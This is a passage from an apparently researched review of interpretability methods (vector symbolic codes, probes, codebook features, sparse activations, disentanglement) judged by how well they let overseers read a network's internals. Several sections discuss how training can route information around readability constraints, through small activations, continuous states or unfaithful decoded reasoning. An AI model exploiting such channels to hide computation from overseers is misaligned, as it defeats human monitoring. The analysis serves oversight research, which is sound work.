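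Carzaniga, Hersche and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Lessons on Vector-Symbolic Architectures in Deep Learning-Inspired Environments*, found that the choice of scheme matters less for retrieval. Plate's scheme, plain elementwise multiplication and HLB retrieved items equally well, both without noise and with noise that imitated processing by a neural network, but Plate's scheme was up to three or four times slower. Alam and colleagues' deep-learning tests measured performance on whole tasks, so the two sets of results do not conflict. Carzaniga and colleagues also replaced the search through the vocabulary with a linear readout, which sped up reading without affecting retrieval.

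### An arithmetic program inside Llama

In *Improving Rule-based Reasoning in LLMs using Neurosymbolic Representations*, Dhanraj and Eliasmith (2025) worked with Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. Their system reads an arithmetic question from the hidden state at layer 17, solves it with a Python function and writes the answer back into the hidden state.

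The encoder is a single matrix. It converts the hidden state at the last token into a code of 2,048 numbers that follows Plate's scheme. For "What is 910 mod 213?", which asks for the remainder when 910 is divided by 213, the encoder should produce

n₁⊛(hundreds⊛9 + tens⊛1 + ones⊛0) + n₂⊛(hundreds⊛2 + tens⊛1 + ones⊛3) + type⊛modulo

where ⊛ is circular convolution and each name or digit stands for a fixed vector. Unbinding n₂ and then "hundreds" gives a noisy vector that should be most similar to the vector for 2. At layer 17, the encoder misread the ones digit 0.49% of the time, the tens digit 1.2% and the hundreds digit 0.57%. It did worse at earlier layers, where the model had not yet gathered the whole question at the last token, and also at later ones. Dhanraj and Eliasmith suggest that other computations have begun to obscure the question by then.

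Next, the system unbinds "type" and compares the result with the eight problem types the encoder learned in training. If the highest similarity is above 0.8, the system runs the Python function for that type. Otherwise, Llama continues as usual. A modulo question scored 1.03 for "modulo". A question about integer division, which was not among the trained types, was also closest to "modulo" but scored 0.57.

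For the example above, the Python function returns 58. Another matrix, the decoder, converts the code for 58 into 4,096 numbers. Dhanraj and Eliasmith first trained the decoder to reconstruct hidden states from their codes. This was not enough, because the later layers normally receive a hidden state that contains the question, not the answer, so they trained the decoder further to raise the probability of the correct answer. The new hidden state is the average of the decoder's output and the original hidden state.

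| Task | With the rule | Llama alone | Step-by-step prompting | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modulo | 98.7% | 53.5% | 69.7% | 51.5% |
| Multiplication | 95.6% | 1.1% | 25.3% | 4.5% |
| Greatest common divisor | 94.2% | 62.6% | 93.2% | 74.5% |
| Least common multiple | 87.3% | 2.5% | 10.8% | 2.0% |
| Square, then modulo | 58.9% | 7.0% | 32.7% | 5.5% |
| Bitwise AND | 91.2% | 2.7% | 5.5% | 9.0% |
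| Bitwise XOR | 99.4% | 6.7% | 1.1% | 8.0% |
| Bitwise OR | 97.6% | 4.4% | 7.8% | 10.5% |
| Addition (untrained) | 98.2% | 100.0% | 78.8% | 46.5% |
| Integer division (untrained) | 97.4% | 95.2% | 94.3% | 72.0% |

Across the eight trained tasks, average accuracy rose from 17.6% to 90.4%. Dhanraj and Eliasmith report that the system solved 15.4 times more problems than step-by-step prompting or fine-tuning. That figure averages the ratios for the individual tasks, so it depends heavily on tasks like XOR, where step-by-step prompting solved almost none of the problems. In total, the system solved about 2.9 times as many problems as step-by-step prompting and 4.4 times as many as fine-tuning. Python did the arithmetic, so these scores measure how reliably the system read the question and delivered the answer, not whether the vector symbolic code made Llama better at reasoning.

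The scores on the untrained tasks, however, are high because the system is designed to leave Llama alone when it detects that it has no suitable rule, and Llama was already good at addition and integer division. These scores therefore do not show that the code extends to new operations. Leaving Llama alone is still a useful safeguard, and none of the non-mathematical questions that Dhanraj and Eliasmith tried came above the threshold.

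The method also worked on Llama 3.2 1B, where it raised average accuracy over all ten tasks from 24.3% to 80.5%. The smaller model reached 83% on squaring followed by modulo, compared with 58.9% for the larger one. Dhanraj and Eliasmith suggest that the larger model scored low because the two-step calculation is complex, which makes it harder to steer the model from a single layer, but the smaller model's higher score on the same task makes that explanation less convincing.

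As an oversight tool, the encoder is a probe with a structured output. It shows that the digits and the operation are decodable at layer 17, but not that Llama uses them in that form. The decoder's success shows only that later layers respond to what it writes. Half of the original hidden state stays in the mixture, and the hidden states at earlier tokens do not change. Later layers can therefore still use information outside the code, and Dhanraj and Eliasmith did not test how much they do.

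### Codes read out of ordinary models

In *Hyperdimensional Probe*, Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025) extended this kind of reading to six existing models, from GPT-2 medium with 355 million parameters to Llama 4 Scout with 109 billion. They gave the models analogies with the last word missing, such as "Denmark : krone = Mexico : ?". The target code was Denmark⊙krone + Mexico⊙peso, with each number in the code reduced to +1 or −1. They trained a separate network with 55 to 71 million parameters to produce this code from a compressed summary of the model's later layers. Unbinding "Mexico" from the code should then give "peso".

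The probe's top answer was the missing word in 83% of cases, averaged over the six models. Llama 4 Scout was among the best by this measure, although its own next-word prediction was correct only 8% of the time. Bronzini and colleagues infer that the model's hidden state often contained an answer that the model did not output. Part of the gap arose simply because the model often predicted a space first.

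Another explanation is that the probe itself had learned the answers. The test used the same word pairs as the training data and changed only the wording, to "Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to". A probe of that size could learn that Mexico goes with peso and supply "peso" whenever it detected Mexico and the topic of currency. Bronzini and colleagues took steps to prevent this but could not directly measure how well those steps worked. They also had no way to turn an edited code back into a hidden state, so they could not test whether the models used what the probe found.

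Results were weaker on ordinary questions about Wikipedia passages. For Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine similarity between the predicted and correct codes was 0.44, compared with 0.89 for the analogies. The probe found no concepts in 88% of the mathematical analogies.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, provide much stronger evidence because they worked in the opposite direction. Instead of reading symbols out of a vector, they tried to rebuild the whole vector from symbols and then put the rebuilt version into the network. Their equation is

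E ≈ W(f₁⊗r₁ + f₂⊗r₂ + …) + b

Again, f and r are filler and role vectors, ⊗ is the tensor product, and W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result to fit the network's coordinates. The researchers choose the roles, and training finds the values of f, r, W and b that best match the network's states. McCoy and colleagues note that all the major VSAs are special cases of this equation, so a good fit does not show which VSA a network resembles.

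The first experiments used small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. The best roles gave each letter's position from both ends of the list. With these roles, the rebuilt vectors produced the correct output at least 97% of the time on average for every combination of task and network type. When all letters had the same role, so that the equation recorded the letters but not their order, the rebuilt vectors worked poorly.

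The largest test used GPT-OSS-20b, an openly available OpenAI model, on arithmetic, syllogisms, short Python programs and three ways of rewriting sentences. McCoy and colleagues replaced the vectors for all the varying parts of the input, at every layer, with vectors from the equation. Average accuracy dropped by at most 2.4 percentage points on any task. To keep the drop this small, they had to design roles for each task, such as "adjective describing the object" or "second letter in the list called x".

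They also edited parts of the structure. For "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the contribution of "polite" as an adjective of the object and added its contribution as an adjective of the subject. GPT-OSS then usually behaved as though the sentence were "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 kinds of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%. Changing which word filled a role worked almost as well when they edited only that word's vector. Changing a word's role worked much less well unless they also edited the vectors of other tokens, so the model seems to spread information about structure across the sentence.

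To test whether the equation had simply memorised a separate vector for each pair of word and role, McCoy and colleagues left some pairs out when they fitted it. The equation still handled many of the missing pairs far better than a memorised list could, except in a few cases, including GPT-OSS on arithmetic. This suggests that the models usually combine words and roles systematically.

In another experiment, McCoy and colleagues trained a separate network to reconstruct a sentence from the vector for its final full stop. The network exactly reconstructed 71% of complex sentences from vectors in a middle layer of GPT-OSS. It reconstructed 96% from vectors produced by the fitted equation, although it was not trained on any of these. McCoy and colleagues interpret this as evidence that GPT-OSS's own vectors follow the symbolic pattern imperfectly, and that the equation removes the noise.

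### Would imposing a code still be worthwhile?

If ordinary training already produces structure of this kind, imposing a code may be easier than it looks. Dhanraj and Eliasmith needed only one matrix to convert Llama's hidden states into their code. The experiment with GPT-OSS also gives a first indication of how much performance drops when later layers receive only rebuilt vectors. The drop was at most 2.4 points, without any retraining to help the model adapt.

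The estimate is probably optimistic for general use. McCoy and colleagues rebuilt the vectors from known inputs, and decoding the symbols from the model's states instead would add errors. Their tasks also had fixed formats and rules that a simple program could follow. They suspect the departures from exact structure may help a model combine rules with the looser statistical associations of natural language. If so, a strict code could hurt performance more on open-ended text.

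The same findings are weaker evidence that imposing a code is unnecessary. Fitting the equation requires a hypothesis about the roles for each task, and the experiments on this one model took more than 3,000 hours on high-end GPUs. The structure is not guaranteed to survive further training, and it may be least reliable for unfamiliar inputs. McCoy and colleagues point out that networks often fail on new combinations of familiar items, and suggest that networks may develop systematic representations only for combinations that appeared in training. The code of Vankov and Bowers helped most on new combinations, although the multiplicative code of Hersche and colleagues did not help on them.

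A more basic limitation is that the equation describes only the input. For 7 + −6 × 3, it adds a separate contribution for each number in its role. A product depends on both numbers jointly, so a sum of separate contributions cannot represent the intermediate result −18 in a general way. GPT-OSS still solved nearly as many arithmetic problems with the substituted vectors, so it must have done the multiplication afterwards, at positions the equation did not cover. An overseer already has the question and wants to see the working, which the equation leaves out. A prescribed code could in principle include roles for intermediate results, but the network would have to learn to use them.

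The evidence on that point comes from small models. The largest network clearly trained to produce a vector symbolic code as an intermediate step in these experiments was ResNet-18, which has about 11 million parameters and was trained on visual puzzles. Llama 3.1 8B is about 700 times larger, but Dhanraj and Eliasmith trained only the two matrices they attached to it, which have about 17 million parameters in total. Training therefore put no pressure on Llama itself to move its computation into the code or to route it elsewhere.

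None of these studies appears to have checked whether a network trained to use a code also stores information outside it. One test would be to rebuild the vector from the decoded record, subtract it from the hidden state, and train a probe on the remainder. Another would be to replace the hidden state with the rebuilt vector and see whether the network's behaviour changes. McCoy and colleagues made that substitution and found a small drop in performance, but their model had not been trained to use a code and so had none to work around. Their result may not predict what would happen in a model trained with one.

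## Codebooks and sparse activations

A layer with a codebook compares what it has computed with every vector on a learned list, keeps the few closest and passes only their sum to later layers. This is much like cleanup in a vector symbolic architecture (VSA), but it happens inside the network on every input. Anything the chosen vectors don't capture is discarded, so the network can't carry hidden information past that layer in the noise. People still have to work out what each learned vector means.

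A looser approach keeps the network's own coordinates and pushes most of their values towards zero. Anthropic researchers tried this before anyone put codebooks into language models, and the way it went wrong helps explain why a stricter rule might be useful.

### Information hidden in small activations

A transformer layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token's vector separately. Many of the individual units in an MLP block, called neurons, respond to several unrelated things, as one would expect if the network stores features in superposition.

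Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to get more neurons to respond to one thing each. They changed the function that an MLP block applies to its neurons to

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that sum to 1, with most of the total going to the largest numbers. Multiplying each number by its share suppresses small values relative to large ones, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature stored in a single neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), survives almost intact, but one spread evenly over four neurons, such as (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size. This pushes training toward giving features their own neurons.

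In preliminary tests, this made neurons much easier to read, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Adding an extra layer normalization after the new function restored the lost performance. Modified models with 10 million to 50 billion parameters then performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

To measure readability, some of the researchers spent a minute or two on each neuron, looking at about 20 passages that activated it strongly, without knowing which model it came from. They marked a neuron as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers, it rose only from 33% to 42%. With 60 neurons examined per model, that is a difference of about five neurons, which could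 easily be chance.

As a side effect, the normalization step enlarges any vector that is small overall, because it subtracts the vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation. For example, SoLU shrinks the pattern (1, −1, 1, −1), which is spread over four neurons, to about (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06), and normalization turns that back into (1, −1, 1, −1). Elhage and colleagues came to believe that at least part of the recovered performance was due to superposed features passing through in small activations.

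They checked this on a neuron that responded to the words "left" and "right". One of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples by whether they were related to those words. After normalization, the weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated. The check was informal and unblinded, but the effect looked striking.

This is some of the clearest evidence so far that training can circumvent a constraint meant to keep representations readable. The restriction reduced performance, an added component restored it, and the restored performance seems to have depended partly on what the restriction was meant to remove. Someone who looked only at the neurons before normalization could wrongly think they had seen every feature. Elhage and colleagues still regarded SoLU as an improvement because it made many more features readable. They later became more pessimistic about their measure because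 a neuron's strongest activations reveal little about its weak ones, especially once training favours clean strong activations.

### How a codebook works

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) eliminated small activations altogether in *Codebook Features*. Each codebook holds C vectors, called codes, with C usually 10,000. The codebook computes the cosine similarity between a component's output a and every code, then replaces a with the sum of the k most similar codes.

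Suppose k is 2 and the codes are (2, 0), (0, 2), (1, 1) and (−1, 1). For a = (3.2, 0.9), the cosine similarities are 0.96, 0.27, 0.87 and −0.49, so the output is the sum of the first and third codes, (2, 0) + (1, 1) = (3, 1). Doubling a to (6.4, 1.8) gives the same output, because cosine similarity ignores length. Each code is either included in the sum or left out, so the network can't hide information in how strongly a code is active.

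This all-or-nothing choice makes training harder because a small change in the activation *a* usually leaves the selection unchanged, so the optimiser gets no signal about how to improve *a*. The usual workaround, the straight-through estimator, calculates the update to *a* as though the codebook had passed *a* on unchanged. Training also updates the selected codes, but not the others.

The loss has two terms:

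total loss = prediction loss + λ × (mean squared difference between a and the sum of its codes)

with λ set to 1. The second term is there because cosine similarity ignores length, so the codes could otherwise keep growing and make training unstable. This term moves only the codes. The rest of the network adapts to the codebook only through the prediction loss.

Tamkin and colleagues started with trained models and fine-tuned the network and its codebooks together. A 410-million-parameter language model fine-tuned this way reached 46.2% next-token accuracy. When they froze the network and fitted the codes only to reconstruct its outputs, accuracy was 28.4%. The network evidently had to change a good deal to work well with the codes.

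Codebooks can also be used to describe an existing model. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) fits one to the hidden states of a frozen language model. This does not affect the model's performance, but the codes have the same weakness as a probe because the model does not compute with them.

### How much information gets through

The number of ways to choose 8 codes from 10,000 sets a limit on what a codebook can transmit for each token:

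log₂(10,000⁸ / 8!) ≈ 106.3 − 15.3 = 91 bits

Tamkin and colleagues compare this with a vector of 1,024 numbers, the width of the 410-million-parameter model's hidden states. Such a vector carries 4,096 bits even at a coarse 4 bits per number.

However, the 91 bits are for one codebook, and this model has one for each of the 16 attention heads in a layer. Together they can transmit 16 × 91 = 1,456 bits per token, about a third of 4,096. That is still a tight limit, but it loosens quickly as k grows. With 64 codes per head, each head can transmit about 554 bits, more than the 256 bits needed to represent its 64 output numbers at 4 bits each.

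The number of codes also makes oversight harder. The model has 384 codebooks across 24 layers, containing 3.84 million codes in total, and 3,072 codes are active on every token when k is 8. Some codes may never activate, but reading the rest would still be an enormous job.

### A test with known states

To test whether codes correspond to real features, Tamkin and colleagues generated data whose features they already knew. They used a finite-state machine with 100 numbered states, each leading to ten randomly chosen successors with equal probability. A small transformer with four layers and 128-dimensional hidden states received sequences of these states one digit at a time. State accuracy is the share of the transformer's generated transitions that the machine allows. Random guessing would score about 10%.

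| Location of codebooks | Codes active (k) | Codebook size | State accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 96.77% |
| Attention heads | 1 | 2,000 | 96.39% |
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 1 | 10,000 | 63.65% |
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 4 | 2,000 | 76.32% |
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 16 | 20,000 | 91.53% |
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 128 | 20,000 | 95.82% |

With one code at every site, the model lost about a third of the valid transitions. Next-token accuracy fell only from 46.4% to 45.3%, because even a perfect model cannot reliably predict which of the ten successors will come next. A small change in a standard measure can therefore hide a large loss of competence.

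With 128 codes, the model performed almost as well as the original, but the codebook was hardly a bottleneck. A choice of 128 codes from 20,000 can carry about 1,112 bits, or 8.7 bits for each of the 128 numbers in an MLP block's output.

The evidence on readability comes from the version with one code per site, which had the lowest accuracy. In its later MLP blocks, some codes activated on the second digit of a particular state. When one of these codes was active, the network was in the corresponding state 97.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.5% for the best individual neurons when set to catch the same share of cases. Other codes responded to a state together with the digit after it. There are 686 such combinations and only 128 numbers available, so these codes separated features that the original network could only have stored in superposition.

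The match was less clean in later layers, where several states often shared a code. These states tended to have similar successors, which suggests that the network was moving from identifying the current state to predicting the next one. A code that seemed to represent "state 40" in one layer might therefore represent something closer to "a state with these successors" in another.

Tamkin and colleagues then tested whether the network used the codes. They replaced the active code with one for a different state, ran the rest of the network, and compared its predictions with those it normally made for that state. Over 500 random pairs of states, swapping the codes in the MLP blocks moved the predictions most of the way to the new state's. Swapping codes for a state plus a digit made the predictions almost identical to the new state's. Swapping codes in a single MLP block, or in all the attention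 heads, had a much smaller effect.

The swaps show that the codes control the predictions, which a probe could not have shown. They also suggest why accuracy fell so little when only the attention heads had codebooks. The network seems to track the state mainly in its MLP blocks, which that version left unconstrained. If so, accuracy stayed high because the codebooks did not capture the most important information.

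### The cost in language models

Tamkin and colleagues also fine-tuned the 410-million-parameter model on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Model | Codebooks | Loss | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | None | 2.41 | 50.52% |
| 410M | Attention heads, k = 64 | 2.55 | 48.44% |
| 410M | MLP blocks, split into 16 groups, k = 64 | 2.57 | 48.46% |
| 410M | Attention heads, k = 8 | 2.74 | 46.68% |
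| 410M | MLP blocks, k = 100 | 3.03 | 42.47% |
| 160M | None | 2.72 | 46.75% |

With eight codes per attention head, the model performed about as well as an unconstrained model with 160 million parameters, which is less than half its size. Codebooks also cut the speed of generating text by about half, even with a fast search for the closest codes. Performance dropped less in a one-layer model trained on children's stories. Its loss rose from 1.57 to 1.66 with codebooks on the attention heads and did not rise with 100 codes on the MLP block.

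No WikiText model had codebooks on both its attention heads and its MLP blocks. The component without codebooks added ordinary continuous vectors to the residual stream. Tamkin and colleagues also left the residual stream itself intact, because it is important for training deep networks. An overseer who could read every code in the attention version would still know only what the attention heads had added to the residual stream.

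The codes influenced what the model wrote. Tamkin and colleagues looked for codes that were active on more than half the tokens in a passage and seemed to track its topic, then switched them on while the model generated text. When they replaced all the active codes in the relevant heads, the share of texts that mentioned video games rose from 2.5% to 75%, and the share that mentioned football rose from 7.5% to 95%. The test counted simple keywords, so any text with the word "game" counted as being about video games. Even so, the large increases show that these codes can set a topic, though not that information about the topic passes only through them.

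### What a code's name is worth

Tamkin and colleagues found codes that, based on the text that activated them, appeared to stand for months, names beginning with B, and years in the 2000s. These codes picked out their apparent subjects with over 30% higher precision than the best neurons. However, the researchers wrote the tests to suit codes that already looked interpretable, and they acknowledged that this might favour the codes.

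Other codes were harder to name. One that seemed to be about fighting could activate on "the" but not on the adjacent word "quarrel", perhaps because the network stores information on nearby tokens and retrieves it later. In the finite-state models, some codes showed no discernible pattern.

A code's name may fit the examples and still leave out something important. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) used codebooks to interpret existing models, including models that classify film reviews. The word "entertainment" was assigned to one code in a negative review and to another in a positive review. Of the first code's tokens, 91% came from negative reviews, and of the second's, 97% came from positive ones. Someone who had seen only a few examples might name both codes "entertainment" and miss that they also reflected the reviewer's opinion.

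Codes might also have meanings only in combination. Tamkin and colleagues give the example of a network that uses codes 1 and 2 together for happiness, and codes 1 and 3 together for cars. They argue that this would be hard to arrange when the network selects codes by simple similarity. The argument is plausible, but it is not experimental evidence, and 91 bits allow a great many combinations. A code's name is therefore best treated as a hypothesis. Swapping codes can test it, but only for the effects that someone thinks to measure.

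### Sparse networks without codebooks

Some later work makes hidden states sparse without a list of codes. In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from scratch so that most layers keep only the 64 largest numbers in the hidden state and set the rest to zero. This rule applies to the residual stream itself, unlike the codebooks on attention heads or MLP blocks. The last two layers are exempt because making them sparse hurt performance.

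The same coordinate can therefore keep its meaning from layer to layer. Takahashi and colleagues followed a coordinate that responded to the word "work" and spread through nearly all the layers during training. Raising its value made the model write about machines and engines, although the text was garbled.

Their results are less encouraging than their description of the performance loss as modest suggests. In the largest model, with 24 layers and hidden states of 2,048 numbers, perplexity rose from 9.33 to 11.63. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell from 64% to 33%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers.

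The 64 surviving numbers can also still take any positive value, so their exact values can hide information in a way that codebooks prevent. Choosing which 64 of the 2,048 coordinates are active conveys about 407 bits. Their exact values, at 16 bits each, could convey up to 1,024 more. An overseer who read only the names of the active coordinates could miss most of the information the hidden state could carry.

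Removing activation strengths does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) fitted tools similar to sparse autoencoders to existing models but forced every feature to be 0 or 1. The average feature became easier to interpret, but the tools reproduced the models' computations less accurately. A few features also had no clear meaning and were active on more than half of all tokens, whereas no feature in the continuous version was active on more than 10%. When weighted by how often they were active, the binary features were slightly less interpretable than the continuous ones.

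They suggest that information from weak activations had moved into these very frequent features, so that when one tries to remove it, "it gets pushed somewhere else". This is still a hypothesis, and it concerns tools fitted to a frozen model, not a network trained to compute with binary features. The same thing could happen in a codebook, though. Tamkin and colleagues found that a few of their codes were active extremely often, and compared this pattern to word frequencies in ordinary language.

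Another line of work restricts the connections between components instead of the hidden states. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that when most of the weights were zero, the parts of a network needed for simple tasks were roughly 16 times smaller than in ordinary models of similar pretraining loss. The residual stream also became sparser as a side effect. Sparse weights make it easier to trace how a network computes something, but they do not specify what the resulting activations mean.

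### Codes as reasoning steps

Some models now reason in a series of continuous vectors instead of words, which is faster but leaves nothing for a person to read. In *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced those vectors with codes from a codebook of 10,000.

In one study, researchers turned about a million written solutions into images and compressed each image into a short series of vectors. They replaced each vector with the nearest code in a codebook and trained a decoder to recover the original text from the codes. They then added the codes to a language model's vocabulary and trained it to produce a series of codes before its answer, which the decoder could translate into text. During a final stage of reinforcement learning, the model earned part of its reward when another language model could reach the right answer from the decoded text.

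On MATH-500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, the largest model (8 billion parameters) solved 54.0% using about 30 codes per problem. The same model solved 69.4% when trained to reason in about 310 ordinary tokens, 37.8% with continuous vectors and 33.5% with no intermediate steps. Reasoning in codes therefore gave more than half the benefit of written reasoning at roughly a tenth of the length.

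The translations were less reliable than the answers. In one example, the decoder correctly showed 180 × 3 = 540 but changed metres to miles. In another, it worked out Eliza's pay correctly but called her Ethan. Chang and colleagues regard these as trivial errors that do not affect the mathematics. Such errors could be serious for an overseer who needs to know, for example, whether a model is sending a file to Alice or to Bob.

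The reward does not guarantee faithful translations either. It encourages decoded text that leads to the right answer, but the text could do so even if the model reached that answer another way. The hidden states behind each code also remain continuous, and later tokens can draw on them through attention, bypassing the codes. A transformer that reasons in ordinary words can bypass its words in the same way, but the overseer can read those words without a decoder.

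This kind of readability may not require discrete codes. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) finds that researchers can often recover the correct reasoning steps from continuous vectors by comparing the vectors with the model's vocabulary. The stronger argument for codes may be that they were more accurate than continuous vectors in these experiments.

### Codebooks at larger scale

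The largest language model covered here with an internal codebook is NCP-ArchPreview, which has 8.9 billion parameters and was trained on 5.73 trillion tokens. The Intern-NCP Team's *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) presents it mainly as a way to improve performance. The model averages its hidden states over each group of four tokens and learns to predict the average for the next group, which the team calls a concept. It splits each average into 32 segments of 128 numbers, and each segment has its own codebook of 128 entries.

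The model takes a weighted average of all 128 entries in each codebook, and the weights can take any positive values that sum to 1. This leaves up to 127 free numbers in a segment of 128, so the codebooks limit the range of the prediction but barely reduce the amount of information it can carry. Choosing one entry per segment would instead limit a concept to 32 × 7 = 224 bits. The model then adds the prediction to a token stream that is continuous throughout, so later layers can use the codebooks' contribution but do not have to.

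The model matched the final pretraining loss of OLMo-3-7B, the smaller model it was based on, after training on 51.3% as many tokens. In a shorter comparison, it nearly matched an ordinary model of its own size with 85% of the computation. These are good results for an architecture with codebooks, but they are little evidence of how much a readable bottleneck would reduce training efficiency, because this model does not have one.

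The language models whose layers had to use hard codes are much smaller. Gao and colleagues note in their 2026 survey that the results for codebook features come from relatively small models and a limited set of tasks, and they regard larger scales as an open question. Codes have worked as reasoning tokens in a model with 8 billion parameters, but the largest clear test of codes as a constraint on the layers themselves is still the 410-million-parameter model.

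## Disentanglement penalties and the limits of unlabelled structure

Codebooks restrict the form of a hidden state but leave people to work out what each code means. Research on disentanglement was more ambitious. It tried to give each underlying factor of the data, such as the size or brightness of an object in a picture, its own variable without using labels. The usual method is a penalty that pushes the variables towards statistical independence. A theorem and a large experiment later showed that independence alone isn't enough to identify the factors, because many different sets of variables can be equally independent.

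### The variational autoencoder

An autoencoder has two parts. An encoder compresses an input x, usually an image, into a short list of numbers z, and a decoder reconstructs the image from z. Researchers call these numbers latent variables, or latents. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each latent, and the decoder receives a random draw from the bell curve they describe. Training minimises the average over all images of

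reconstruction error + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

Here q(z|x) is the distribution of the draws for image x. The reference distribution p(z) makes every latent an independent standard Gaussian, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. For a single latent it equals

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

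A latent that carries no information about the image can keep μ at 0 and σ at 1, which makes its KL term zero. With μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, the KL term is about 3.8. The KL term therefore penalizes latents for carrying information, and using a latent lowers the total loss only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than it increases the KL term.

### From β-VAE to total correlation

The β-VAE multiplies the KL term by a number β greater than 1. Its forerunner, *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2016), compared this stronger penalty to constraints on the brain's visual system. The penalty was meant to limit the network's capacity so that it would stop storing the same information twice and pick out the factors that vary independently.

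The disadvantage is blurrier images. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, explain why by splitting the average KL term in two:

average KL = I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

The mutual information I(x; z) measures how much information the latents carry about the image, and q(z) is the distribution of the latents over the whole data set. Only the second term encourages independence, but a larger β penalises both terms, so the latents also carry less information about the image.

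Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE keeps the ordinary VAE loss and adds γ × TC(z), where γ sets the strength of the penalty and TC is the total correlation:

TC(z) = KL(q(z) ‖ q(z₁) q(z₂) … q(z_d))

Total correlation measures how far the latents' joint distribution is from the product of their individual distributions. It is zero exactly when the latents are independent. For two Gaussian latents with correlation ρ it equals −½ ln(1 − ρ²), or about 0.51 when ρ is 0.8.

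Calculating the total correlation directly would require a pass through the whole data set at every training step. Kim and Mnih take a batch of latent vectors and shuffle each coordinate separately across the batch, which removes any dependence between coordinates. They then train a second network to tell real vectors from shuffled ones and estimate the total correlation from the probabilities it assigns. *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) independently introduced the β-TCVAE, which uses an equivalent penalty but needs no second network.

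Kim and Mnih warn that a low total correlation is necessary but not sufficient for disentanglement. Latents that contain only noise are independent too.

### Two factors rotated by 45 degrees

Suppose that two independent standard Gaussian factors generate a set of images, with z₁ setting an object's size and z₂ its brightness. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new variables:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

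u₁ and u₂ each have mean 0 and variance ½ + ½ = 1. Their covariance is ½(1 − 1) = 0. Uncorrelated variables that are jointly Gaussian are independent, so u₁ and u₂ have the same joint distribution as size and brightness. Their total correlation is also zero, and any other penalty on the distribution would be equal for the two pairs. A decoder that first undoes the rotation would produce the same images.

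The two pairs are very different for someone trying to read them:

| Size z₁ | Brightness z₂ | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1.41 | −1.41 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

A value of 1.41 on u₁ could mean that an object is large, bright, or somewhat large and somewhat bright, and changing u₁ by hand would alter both size and brightness.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this problem is general. For any two or more independent factors with a probability density, there are infinitely many reversible transformations that leave the joint distribution unchanged while making every new variable depend on every old one. This holds even for non-Gaussian factors, because one can stretch each into a Gaussian, rotate them together, and stretch back. A method given only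 the images can't distinguish the true factors from a complete mixture of them. To succeed, it needs further assumptions that are built into the model and suit the data.

VAEs do often find recognisable factors, so they must contain some such assumption. In *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024, revised 2026), Allen traces it to the encoder adding noise to each latent separately. Suppose that size changes the image much more than brightness does, and in a different way. The image then determines size more precisely than brightness, so the remaining uncertainty forms an ellipse aligned with the two factors. In the rotated coordinates the ellipse is tilted, which separate noise on each latent can't reproduce, so the loss is higher. Allen proves that, under certain conditions, this leaves only one set of independent components, apart from their order and sign.

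Those components may still differ from the ones a person would name. Suppose instead that size and brightness change the image equally strongly and in overlapping ways, because both add light. In a linear model, the ellipse then lines up with u₁ and u₂, so the mixture has the lowest loss. The images would be the same whichever set of factors had produced them, so Allen considers the original factors immaterial in such cases. An overseer, however, wants the original factors.

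Allen also shows that, outside the linear case, the effect holds only approximately and on average. He suggests this may be why VAEs disentangle inconsistently.

### Twelve thousand models

Locatello and colleagues measured that inconsistency. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image data sets with known factors. They ran each method at six penalty strengths, with 50 random seeds for each. The seeds determine the starting weights and other random parts of training. They then scored how well each model separated the factors.

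The choice of method explained on average 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. A run with a poor setting and a lucky seed often scored higher than one with a good setting and an unlucky seed.

This matters more because no measure available without labels, such as reconstruction error or total correlation, reliably identified the good runs. Settings that worked on one data set also transferred poorly to another. Judged by the same score, they matched or beat a randomly chosen model only 59.3% of the time.

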